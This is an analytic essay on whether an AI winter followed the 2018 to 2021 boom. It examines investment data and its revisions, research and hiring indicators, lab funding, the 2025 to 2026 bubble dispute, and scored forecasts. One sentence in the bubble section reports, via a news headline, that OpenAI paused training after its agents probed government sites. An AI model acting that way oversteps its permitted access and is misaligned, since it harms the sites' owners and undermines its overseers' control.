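The most consistent investment series comes from the data company Quid. The latest version appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The total, in billions of dollars, combines private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public.

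| Year | Total | Change in total | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 79.6 | | 43.1 | 21.9 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 58.2 | 36.4 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 73.8 | 39.8 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 145.4 | 175.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 113.0 | 121.4 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 104.3 | 82.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 151.5 | 92.2 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 344.7 | 214.4 |

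Total investment rose every year from 2019 to 2021, when it reached 4.5 times its 2018 level. Private investment, which most directly pays for new work, more than tripled. By this measure, the funding claim was right by a wide margin.

Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) covers only deals involving privately held companies. It excludes companies' internal research, their spending on buildings and computers, and public funding, so a cut in Google's research budget would not show up in it. The growth in training compute up to GPT-3 and Gopher is better evidence that the big laboratories did not make such cuts.

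The series also includes deals that have little to do with AI research. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, the largest acquisitions of 2021 were of Nuance (speech recognition and healthcare software, $19.8 billion), Varian (cancer treatment equipment, $17.2 billion), Proofpoint (email security, $12.4 billion) and Avast (antivirus software, $8 billion). These four deals made up about 80 percent of the report's acquisitions total. The money in an acquisition goes mainly to the previous shareholders, so it adds little to research budgets.

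Large deals also accounted for most of the increase in 2020. The total rose by $119 billion that year, and minority stakes and public offerings contributed about $100 billion of the increase. Private investment grew by only 27 percent.

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The closest thing to a downturn began in 2022, just after the 2019 to 2021 period. Investment fell by 29.8 percent that year, the largest yearly fall in the series, and by another 20.6 percent in 2023. The 2023 total was $201 billion, 44.3 percent below the 2021 peak of about $360 billion.

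US consumer prices rose by about 12 percent between 2021 and 2023, so the 2023 total was worth about $179 billion in 2021 dollars, slightly less than half of the peak. After inflation, investment had recovered to about 61 percent of the peak by 2024, so the fall to about half did not last a second year, whether or not we adjust for prices.

The size of the 2022 fall in investment also depends on how Quid dates large deals. Microsoft agreed to buy Nuance in 2021 and completed the purchase in 2022. The 2022 edition of the AI Index counts the deal in 2021, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists it as the largest of 2022. The 2023 report put the fall at 31 percent, from $276.1 billion to $189.6 billion. If its 2021 total excludes Nuance, moving the deal to 2021 makes the fall 43 percent.

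From 2021 to 2023, the value of acquisitions fell by 53 percent and private investment fell by 28 percent. Start-ups had a harder time raising money, but most of the overall decline came from companies buying fewer or cheaper businesses.

Some measures of interest in AI fell in 2022 and others rose. The number of private funding rounds dropped by 12 percent, and the number of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,669 to 1,392. Private investment fell by 35.5 percent in the United States and 41.3 percent in China. But there were six funding rounds of more than $1 billion, up from four, and employers posted considerably more AI jobs in California, Texas, New York and Washington state, the four states whose trends Stanford HAI plotted.

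The 2022 fall in private investment in AI may not have been a reaction to AI itself. Ray Perrault, co-director of the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that private investment in start-ups of every kind fell that year, and that his group had not established whether AI start-ups lost more or less than the rest. If AI start-ups simply fell along with the rest, the drop is weak evidence that investors had lost confidence in AI.

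### How the same years looked at the time

These figures have changed a great deal since 2021 because Quid keeps adding companies to its database. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* gave total investment in 2020 as $67.9 billion. The 2023 edition gave $146.7 billion for the same year, and the 2026 edition gives $221.9 billion.

The revisions removed an apparent slowdown in private investment. In the 2021 edition, investment growth fell from 59 percent in 2018 to 5.7 percent in 2019 and was 9.3 percent in 2020, so a sceptic could reasonably have concluded that the boom was levelling off. In the latest figures, growth was 35 percent in 2019 and 27 percent in 2020.

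The 2021 edition reported that acquisitions grew by 121.7 percent in 2020, and suggested that the pandemic had hurt small businesses and led to mergers. The latest series shows growth of only 9 percent, so this explanation of the 2020 total has also lost most of its support.

Early counts of newly funded AI companies can make recent years look worse than they were, probably because young companies are slow to appear in databases. Stanford HAI's 2022 AI Index showed a fall from 1,051 companies in 2019 to 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021, which looked like another warning sign. The 2023 edition raised the 2021 count to 1,669, more than double the earlier figure.

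The revisions also reverse the closest earlier case, the 49 percent drop in investment from 2014 to 2015 that Grunewald noted. The 2026 edition shows a rise of about a third instead. A forecaster who used the older figures to estimate how often investment nearly halves would have counted a drop that probably didn't happen.

Estimates of AI investment in 2018 differ widely by source. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a study by PricewaterhouseCoopers and CB Insights that put venture funding for AI start-ups at $9.3 billion that year, up more than 70 percent from the year before. Quid's figure for private investment in 2018 is more than four times as large. A strict test for an AI winter therefore has to compare years within one edition of one data series.

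### Papers, conferences and job advertisements

An AI winter also requires interest to fall, and research papers are the clearest evidence that it didn't. Researchers posted 5,478 AI papers on arXiv, an open online archive, in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, an average increase of 45 percent a year. The number of papers on language grew 35.4 percent from 2019 to 2020, almost as fast as in robotics, the fastest-growing category that year.

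Some of this growth may only reflect a habit of posting work online. Journal publications, which avoid that problem, grew by 19.6 percent in 2019 and 34.5 percent in 2020. AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers also rose, from 1.3 percent in 2011 to 3.8 percent in 2019, so the field was growing faster than science as a whole. However, papers appear months or years after the research receives funding, so a loss of funding would take time to show up in publication counts.

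Conference attendance is a much less useful measure of interest in AI after 2019. Total attendance at nine major conferences almost doubled in 2020, but only one of them, held in February, met in person. Watching online took less time and money, and one robotics conference let people watch its sessions for up to three months. AI Time Journal's *10 Highlights From The 2022 Artificial Intelligence Index Report* gives more than 88,000 attendees for 2021. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) advises caution with such figures and attributes a large jump at one machine-learning conference in 2021 to its online format. The figures do not show a collapse of interest, but we can't use them to measure growth.

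Job advertisements are the main evidence of a decline between 2019 and 2021. American employers posted 325,724 AI jobs in 2019 and 300,999 in 2020. Stanford HAI reports a fall of 8.2 percent, though the fall is 7.6 percent by its own numbers. AI's share of all American job postings also fell, for the first time in six years, so a general fall in hiring during the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

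After declining, AI's share of American job postings rose to 0.9 percent in 2021, and postings that asked for machine-learning skills reached nearly three times their 2018 level. Postings are a poor measure of hiring, because an employer can advertise a job several times or never fill it. LinkedIn's data, which come from members who report a new employer, showed that AI hiring grew during 2020 in the countries covered.

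Executives' mentions of AI in calls with investors fell by 8.5 percent in 2020, and a McKinsey survey found no increase in the share of companies using AI. Half of the respondents said the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27 percent said they had increased it, and fewer than a quarter said they had reduced it.

The pandemic partly tested the worry that a recession might lead all the large sponsors to cut AI research at once. They evidently did not in 2020, but that recession was short, and demand for online services rose during it. A longer recession that hit technology companies harder could have had a different result.

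### Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind

Global investment totals give little information about who was paying for larger language models. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. This was only about 1 percent of the 2019 total in Quid's series, but it would have paid for more than 200 training runs like GPT-3's at $4.6 million each.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, so Microsoft was paying for results it expected later. The deal also brought Microsoft some business, because OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud computers. One such agreement could keep language models improving even if venture capital became scarce, but it also meant that much of the progress could have stopped if one company had changed its mind.

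DeepMind depended in the same way on Alphabet, Google's parent company. *AI Winter Sets In* puts DeepMind's cost to Alphabet at $570 million as of 2018 and says some observers feared the expense would damage confidence throughout the industry. That amount matches the 2018 loss in the accounts DeepMind filed in Britain, which show staff as its largest expense.

The loss was less than 3 percent of the roughly $20 billion a year that Carey estimated Google spent on research and development, though it looks large for a research laboratory. Alphabet could keep covering it for as long as it believed in the research.

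DeepMind's accounts are also a poor measure of its commercial success. Its revenue came mainly from other Alphabet companies, so its losses depended on how much they paid for its services. DeepMind reported a small profit in 2020, when those payments rose sharply, so the profit is not evidence that it had found many outside customers. Alphabet kept supporting DeepMind, which is what matters for the funding claim.

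### How parts of the field shrank while the whole grew

Owners gave up several well-known AI businesses between 2019 and 2021. Uber announced in December 2020 that it would hand its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora, and Lyft agreed in April 2021 to sell its own to a Toyota subsidiary. Element AI, a Montreal company co-founded by Yoshua Bengio, was one of Canada's most prominent AI start-ups. In November 2020 it agreed to be bought by the software company ServiceNow, reportedly for less than it had raised from investors.

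Someone who followed only these companies could have believed that a winter had begun. Money was moving between uses of AI, however, and a large gain in one area could hide losses in many others. The 2021 edition's figures for private investment show how:

- Private investment reached a little over $40 billion in 2020, an increase of 9.3 percent, or roughly $3.5 billion.
- Companies working on drug discovery received $13.8 billion of this, 4.5 times as much as in 2019, so their funding rose by about $10.7 billion.
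- Investment in everything else must therefore have fallen by about $7 billion, or roughly a fifth.

In the figures available in early 2021, total investment set a record while investment in most of the field fell. Later revisions raised the totals, so investment outside drug discovery may have fallen less than those figures indicated, or not at all.

Investors kept funding self-driving cars even as companies left the business. Self-driving cars were the second-largest area of private AI investment in 2020, at $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the total. In 2025 they attracted about $7.9 billion, but this was only 2 percent of the total because most of the new money went to other areas.

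A failed company also does less damage to the field when others can use its staff and technology. Lisp machines and expert-system rules had few other uses, but deep learning engineers could move from self-driving cars to language or drug discovery and use many of the same methods and chips. ServiceNow bought Element AI because it wanted the company's researchers to work on ServiceNow products.

Michael Littman told the AIhub panel in 2020 that he was becoming less worried about an AI winter, and by September 2021 he thought the danger had passed. *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) quotes him as saying that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter in the last five years". Littman accepted that expectations had been extremely high five years earlier, and companies were still testing driverless cars in only a few cities. He had a personal stake in the field's success,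 but the investment figures support his view.

Vanian's newsletter also reported a new delivery service from Ford, Walmart and Argo AI, a self-driving car company. Argo closed thirteen months later. Self-driving companies were still failing in 2022, while researchers were getting better results from language models.

### Early commercial use of language models

Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019 and expected it to help with about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT helped interpret small words that change the meaning of a search. For example, a search about visas for a Brazilian travelling to the United States contains mostly the same words as one about visas for an American travelling to Brazil, but needs a different answer. Microsoft also put BERT into its search engine.

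Google's use of BERT in Search was the clearest answer to the complaint that language models had no practical use. Search was already one of the most profitable products in the world, so even a small improvement could justify the research. But nobody outside Google could tell how much extra revenue BERT brought in, because Google charged for advertisements, not searches.

In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected customers access to GPT-3 through a programming interface. A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. OpenAI later charged customers by the amount of text the model processed. A small business could use GPT-3 without the large datasets and specialists that Hanson had thought deep learning needed.

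Output quality was a bigger obstacle. Vanian describes research in which GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence 66 percent of the time, but only 20 percent after the researchers replaced "Muslims" with "Christians". A company could not safely show such text to its customers without checking it.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggests lines of code as a programmer types, using an OpenAI model trained on public code. Writing code was a promising use for a language model because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But researchers at New York University found security flaws in about 40 percent of the code Copilot wrote for a set of security-critical tasks. Copilot was free during the preview, so it earned no subscription revenue before the end of 2021.

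Businesses were using language technology by 2020, but not very widely. In McKinsey's survey that year, 13 percent of respondents said their companies used software that understands text, and 11 percent said their companies used software that generates it. The survey did not separate large pretrained models from older methods, so the share that used anything like GPT-3 was probably much lower.

*AI Winter Sets In* argued in 2019 that AI was already earning enough revenue to sustain investment. This was plausible for advertising, search and speech recognition, though the article gave no revenue figure and came from a company that teaches AI courses. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not earn enough to sustain investment in them. Much of the money for large language models came from companies' profits on other products, which they invested because they expected the models to become valuable.

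In September 2021, Vanian still expected executives and investors to keep funding AI in the hope of useful products. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor, told him that chief executives in medicine and biotechnology were putting their technology officers under extreme pressure to have an AI strategy, and joked that some executives "can't spell A.I.". Such pressure can sustain investment for three years without much revenue. It had also supported the expert-system boom, so it was weaker evidence about the years after 2021.

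### The dispute over an AI bubble in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 people were again predicting a collapse, but the sums involved were much larger and the dispute was mainly about language models. Cambridge Judge Business School links the new worry partly to disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Sceptics mainly argue that companies are investing far more than they earn.

| Measure | Billions of dollars |
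|---|---|
| Global corporate investment in AI, 2025 | 581.7 |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 170.9 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, early 2026 | 25 |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, early 2026 | 19 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing, 2025 | 16.3 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing, 2025 | 6.8 |

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company is more than it earned over the previous year. The revenue figures come from Epoch AI, which tracks company statements and news reports, and Stanford HAI treats them as rough indications.

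OpenAI's spending commitments are a more specific concern. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Oracle for $300 billion of computing over five years, beginning in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026. If sales grow too slowly, OpenAI will have to raise the difference from investors or break the contract, and Oracle could lose money on the data centres it built to fulfil it.

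The investment is also concentrated in a few deals. There were 28 private funding rounds of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 a year earlier, and one OpenAI round raised $40 billion. If a few large investors changed their minds, the total could fall quickly. Governments would struggle to replace the money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at a total of about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone.

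Optimists point to the growth in revenue and use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78 percent in 2024. One estimate, based on asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI, put its value to them at $172 billion a year. But most of them pay little or nothing for it, so companies can't use this value to pay for data centres.

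Revenue kept rising during 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, more than three times the figure in the table. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for OpenAI's even higher figure. If these reports are right, demand is growing much faster than it did for expert systems, and OpenAI's revenue already exceeds its average yearly commitment to Oracle.

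Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, up 77% (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This is more than five times the combined revenue reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison overstates the gap, because the equipment lasts several years and the four companies have many other customers, but it shows that they are still building mainly for future demand.

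Fast revenue growth is good evidence that the products are useful, but it doesn't show whether companies are building too much, because that depends on how long the growth lasts. Investment could fall very far without ending the field. If the 2025 total halved, it would still be $291 billion, more than in any earlier year except 2021. If investment stayed at that level for a second year and interest also fell, the period would count as an AI winter under the strict test.

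Safety concerns led to a different kind of interruption in 2026, when laboratories stopped some training. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It paused training again in September (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*).

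OpenAI had not run out of money. In the month of the second pause, it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026). A safety pause could still lead to a loss of funding if it lasted long enough to delay products whose revenue investors were counting on.

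## Forecasts with stated probabilities and how they turned out

Most people who predicted or dismissed an AI winter in 2018 and 2019 gave neither a probability nor a date, so we can't score their forecasts. A few gave one or both. We can use their record to see how uncertain careful people were and which kinds of question they got wrong, but not to determine what the right probability was in early 2019.

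### How to score a probability

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an AI winter a 10 percent chance scores 0.01 if none comes and 0.81 if one does. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

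With more than two possible outcomes, the usual rule adds up the squared errors for all of them:

$$B=\sum_{i}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. This version runs from 0 to 2, so its scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.

### McCluskey's forecast of December 2019

*Another AI Winter?*, which McCluskey posted on 22 December 2019, is probably the most direct probability forecast of a downturn from these years. He gave a 10 percent chance that AI overall would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40 percent chance that it clearly would not, and a 50 percent chance that the answer would be ambiguous, because he expected some growth to continue but thought busts in enough areas might make the overall trend unclear.

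His 10 percent was close to the historical base rate. The base-rate formula gives a 15 percent chance of a winter starting within five years if we count two past winters, and 8 percent if we count one. However, a "clear decline" could be milder than an AI winter as the strict test defines it.

If the outcome was clearly no decline, his score is

$$(0.1-0)^2+(0.4-1)^2+(0.5-0)^2=0.62$$

| Outcome | McCluskey's score | Score for equal odds on all three |
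|---|---|---|
| Clearly no decline | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Clear decline | 1.22 | 0.67 |

For the part of his period that falls before 2022, the answer is a clear no, because investment rose every year.

The full five years are harder to judge. Total investment fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023, and several driverless-car companies closed or changed hands, which is roughly the complication McCluskey had in mind. But the 2023 total was still nearly twice that of 2019, and language models improved throughout. A clear no seems the better answer for AI overall, although calling the outcome ambiguous would also be reasonable.

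On that reading, he did only slightly better than if he had given every outcome equal odds, mainly because he put half his probability on an unclear result. If we drop the unclear option and rescale, he gave a decline a 20 percent chance, which scores a fairly good 0.04 on the yes-or-no scale. How good his forecast looks therefore depends on how we treat the unclear option.

McCluskey's smaller predictions had mixed results. He was willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019, and they spent vastly more. He also thought that hype aimed at the general public had peaked and would stay lower for at least a year, but GPT-3 set off a wave of excited newspaper articles in 2020. He believed that driverless cars were close to taking off and didn't look much like a bubble, a year before Uber gave its self-driving unit away. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in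 OpenAI, in hindsight the most important clue on his list, confused him because it was well outside the patterns he knew.

### The Metaculus "AI winter index"

In *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"...*, Anthony (2018) asked users of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, to forecast the index's value at the end of 2021. The question opened on 18 June 2018, three weeks after Piekniewski's post about a coming winter. The combined forecast of 79 people was −0.632. Metaculus settled the question in February 2022 at −0.5.

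The users predicted the correct sign, but the sign can't be interpreted without the formula for the index. A negative number might mean that AI activity had fallen, or that it had grown if the index measured the severity of a winter. It is also unclear whether the gap of 0.13 between forecast and result is small, since that depends on the index's scale.

Another problem is that Metaculus accepted forecasts until 1 January 2021, when two of the three years had passed, so a late forecaster could have known about GPT-3 and the pandemic. The index is therefore not evidence for either side of the dispute.

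### Hanson's question about DeepMind

In late 2019 the Foresight Institute, which runs conferences on future technology, asked each speaker at one of its events for a topic for the audience to forecast over the following year. Robin Hanson, who had argued that the AI boom resembled earlier ones, suggested whether the number of people working at DeepMind would fall by 20 percent.

McCluskey at first reported this as Hanson's prediction. Hanson objected that offering a topic is different from predicting it. He had chosen this one because people could check it within a year and its probability was relevant to the other things he had talked about. He stated no probability, so the outcome doesn't count for or against his accuracy.

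One reader put the chance that DeepMind's staff would fall by a fifth at less than 15 percent and offered to bet, noting that it would mean about 170 people losing their jobs. Metaculus asked *By November 2nd, 2020, will 80% or fewer people be employed by...*, using DeepMind's staff of 836 as the baseline. The answer would be yes if DeepMind had 668 employees or fewer on that date. The median forecast among 174 people was 1 percent, and the answer was no.

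By the end this question was easy, because nobody had reported large layoffs and Alphabet was still funding DeepMind. The question was precise, but people would still have disagreed about what a one-fifth fall in staff meant. Before the outcome was known, one reader pointed out that the DeepMind co-founder most involved in practical applications was leaving for Google, so the company might shed applied staff and concentrate on research without losing faith in AI. Another replied that a retreat from applications into research is what a winter looks like, since a boom consists largely of attempts to use the latest method everywhere.

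### Crowd forecasts of computing, language and research papers

Several other groups of forecasters answered questions about parts of the field. The table gives their last combined forecast before each question closed.

| Question | Forecasters | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be significant progress in the 2018 Winograd Schema Challenge? | 72 | 33% | Ambiguous |
| Will anyone train an AI system with $6.02\times10^{23}$ operations before the end of 2018? | 141 | 40% | No |
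| How many AI papers will appear on arXiv from July to September 2020? | not stated | 10,793 | 10,808 |
| How many predictions in the 2020 State of AI Report will its authors judge true a year later? | 31 | 4.0 | 5 |
| How many AI papers will appear on arXiv from July to December 2021? | 66 | 1% for fewer than 26,000 | Fewer than 26,000 |
| How many predictions in the 2021 State of AI Report will its authors judge true a year later? | 31 | 3.1 | 3 |

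Anthony's Winograd question, in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, is the closest to language models. It was never settled, because either "significant progress" was too vague or the contest was too irregular. GPT-2's Winograd result came in February 2019, a few weeks too late to count.

Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* tested the compute trend. The threshold is about 7,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.7 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the record would have passed it in the spring of 2018, about six and a half months after AlphaGo Zero. Forecasters gave only a 40 percent chance for the whole year, but they should have been more sceptical, since neither GPT-3 nor Gopher used that much compute by the estimates in the section on training costs.

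The two questions about papers come from the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021). Both cover any paper that its author filed under artificial intelligence, machine learning, language, computer vision or robotics. For the third quarter of 2020, the average forecast was off by 15 papers out of nearly 11,000.

The same kind of forecast then failed badly for the second half of 2021. The forecasters thought 30,000 to 32,000 papers most likely and gave only 1 percent to the lowest range, which turned out to be correct. Their Brier score was 1.26, worse than the 0.80 they would have scored by giving the five ranges equal odds. Doubling the count for the third quarter of 2020 gives about 21,600 papers for half a year. Compared with that figure, they expected growth of 40 percent or more, and actual growth was at most about 20 percent. The lowest range had no lower limit, so the result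 doesn't show whether the number grew at all. It is a small piece of evidence that research activity slowed late in the period.

The State of AI Report publishes predictions each year and later grades them. Forecasting how many will come true is easier than making the predictions. The median forecast for Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) was about one too low, and the median for Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) was almost exactly right. The State of AI Report counts 53 percent of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as correct. One correct prediction, from 2020, was that attention-based networks such as the transformer would spread from language to computer vision and set records there.

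### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about AI, driverless cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He gave dates instead of probabilities. "By 2020" meant that something would happen in or before 2020, and "no earlier than 2023" meant that it would not happen before 2023. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) assessed the first three years.

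| Event | Brooks's date | His assessment in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | It had happened |
| Venture capitalists realise that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | No earlier than 2021 | Many already had, so he had been too pessimistic |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2022 | Not yet |
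| People in the field agree on the "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | No real candidates |
| A laboratory demonstrates a conversational program that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | No earlier than 2023 | No comment |

Brooks was right to be cautious about cars. He had collected 21 predictions about driverless vehicles that companies and others had made by March 2017, and 12 of them had missed their dates by January 2021. He refused to count Waymo's taxis in a suburb of Phoenix, because people still watched the cars remotely.

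He marked himself more generously on deep learning. He counted an article in *The Economist* about AI's limitations as evidence that the press had declared deep learning's era over, but a technology can have limits without being finished. "No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right at first, since each year without the event counts in their favor. Brooks gave no probabilities, so we can't tell whether he was nearly certain of a date or thought it slightly more likely than not.

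He also wrote in the scorecard that GPT-3 was overhyped. He compared it to a ouija board, in which people see what they want to see, and said its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. He thought nobody would remember 2020 for its advances in AI. A reader asked him to address how transformers improve with scale and why GPT-3 could do arithmetic it hadn't been trained to do.

Within six months, GitHub released Copilot, which ran on another OpenAI language model. Brooks had been right for three years about machines that move through the physical world, but this helped him little in judging language models.

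### What researchers expected of language

Days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, readers of an online forum debated whether it should change their expectations. One thought it hardly affected the chances of human-level AI within a year, because the model got surprising results from simple tricks and a lot of compute, but thought that one new method for reasoning, combined with that much compute, might now produce human-level AI quickly. A second advised against trusting demonstrations, since systems never work as well once outsiders choose the inputs. Others answered that OpenAI had also published a large collection of unselected samples, and that a laboratory can't pick favourable examples on a standard test.

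The participants made sensible arguments and expressed mild surprise, but nobody predicted what GPT-2's successor would be able to do or gave a probability that anyone could later check.

Surveys from the period asked for probabilities, but mostly about the distant future. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists three surveys, from 2017, 2018 and 2019, that gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks by 2061, 2068 and 2060 respectively. A respondent could give any of these dates and still expect either an AI winter or rapid progress before 2022.

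Questions about narrower tasks are more useful. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would match people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Both dates fall after 2021, but GPT-3's convincing news articles in 2020 suggest that the essay date was too late.

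For another milestone, outperforming professional game testers on Atari games without knowledge of specific games, the survey's median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2026. In spring 2020, DeepMind announced that its Agent57 program had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this was probably enough to meet the survey's condition, but advised waiting for more results before drawing conclusions. There was good reason to wait, because in 2020 a milestone with a median date of 2026 could only be early or undecided, so looking only at the settled ones would have made the experts seem too cautious.

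### How much these records can show

Larger collections of questions give some idea of how reliable such forecasts are. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions on whether some development would occur by a certain date. It uses users' combined forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5 percent.

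So the users seem to have expected slightly too much progress. But the questions weren't independent, since a single slow year affects many of them, and more cautious users, at the lower quartile, had expected about 14. Some misses also occurred because nobody attempted the task, or because a team met the technical target but didn't make the journal submission that the question required.

Forecasters did worse on questions that asked for a number. Their middle ranges should have contained the answer half the time, but did so for only 2 of 16 questions, both about the number of papers on some topic. Some of the other answers were above the range and others below, so the forecasters were overconfident but not consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

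Metaculus staff later reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found an average Brier score of 0.207. They argued that this is clearly better than the 0.25 of someone who always answers 50 percent, and that hard questions keep even a perfect forecaster's score high. If an event really has a 30 percent chance, a forecaster who gives exactly 30 percent will average

$$0.3\times(1-0.3)^2+0.7\times(0.3)^2=0.21$$

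That defence is fair, although the company was judging its own product. The more serious difficulty for a three-year forecast is that accuracy fell quickly the further ahead users predicted. On AI questions, their combined forecasts scored 0.205 a month before the answer, 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before, compared with a one-year score of 0.145 across all topics. On this evidence, the crowd's forecasts about AI a year ahead were no better than assigning every question a 50% probability, though the estimate is rough because only 13 AI questions had been open for a full year.

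Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. Those who forecast AI progress tend to be people who already find it important, and some have invested in it. McCluskey, for example, bought Nvidia shares in 2017 and 2018 for AI-related reasons, though he sold them when he thought the price was too high. Such forecasters may share a mistake that adding more of them won't correct.

Even with perfect records, one three-year period can't show which of the probabilities people were arguing about was more accurate. If one forecaster gives a winter a 5 percent chance in every such period and another gives it 10 percent, each period without a winter favours the first by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. It would take 43 such periods in a row, or 129 years, to favour the first by ten to one. The absence of a winter before 2022 is strong evidence against anyone who was sure of one, but very weak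 evidence against someone who gave it a 10 or even 20 percent chance.

### The benchmark contest of 2021

Forecasts of test scores have less of this problem, because they can be wrong by a little or a lot. In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best results on four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that they gave full probability distributions for the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

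Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of math contest problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher scored about 60 percent.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best model in August 2021 scored about 7 percent on MATH, and the forecasters thought a score above 20 percent by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. They didn't expect 52 percent until 2025. Steinhardt found that forecast surprisingly bold, but a Google model nearly reached that score three years early. On MMLU, Gopher passed the June 2022 forecast before the end of 2021.

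*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) places the first year's results in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and notes that Steinhardt and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. Steinhardt's 2022 talk abstract, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, likewise called progress on MATH much faster than predicted. But on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately misleading pictures, scores were below the forecast.

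Progress on the MATH benchmark was hard to forecast because contest problems take many steps, and scores on such tasks can jump suddenly. Someone who extended a straight line from 7 percent would miss such a jump.

This seems to contradict Dillon's finding that fewer things happened than people expected, probably because the two measured different things. Many of his questions depended on whether a particular team chose to do something within a few months, whereas the MATH score depended on the best language model available, and language models were improving quickly. Steinhardt's contest is more relevant to the progress claim. It suggests that paid forecasters who could already see GPT-3's results still expected too little from language models, so a moderate forecast made in February 2019, with much less evidence, would probably have been too low as well.

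Forecasters have since done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the best score was 72.6 percent. The one large error was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

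### Later forecasts of a winter

In March 2023 Grunewald gave a 5 percent chance that annual global investment in AI would fall by at least half before 2030. He thought an AI winter would most likely come from AI products failing to become more useful and profitable, but he also listed regulation, a spectacular accident, a war between great powers and a deep recession as possible causes. One reader put the chance of investment halving above 30 percent but didn't think that would count as an AI winter, since internet use had kept growing after the investment crash of 2000.

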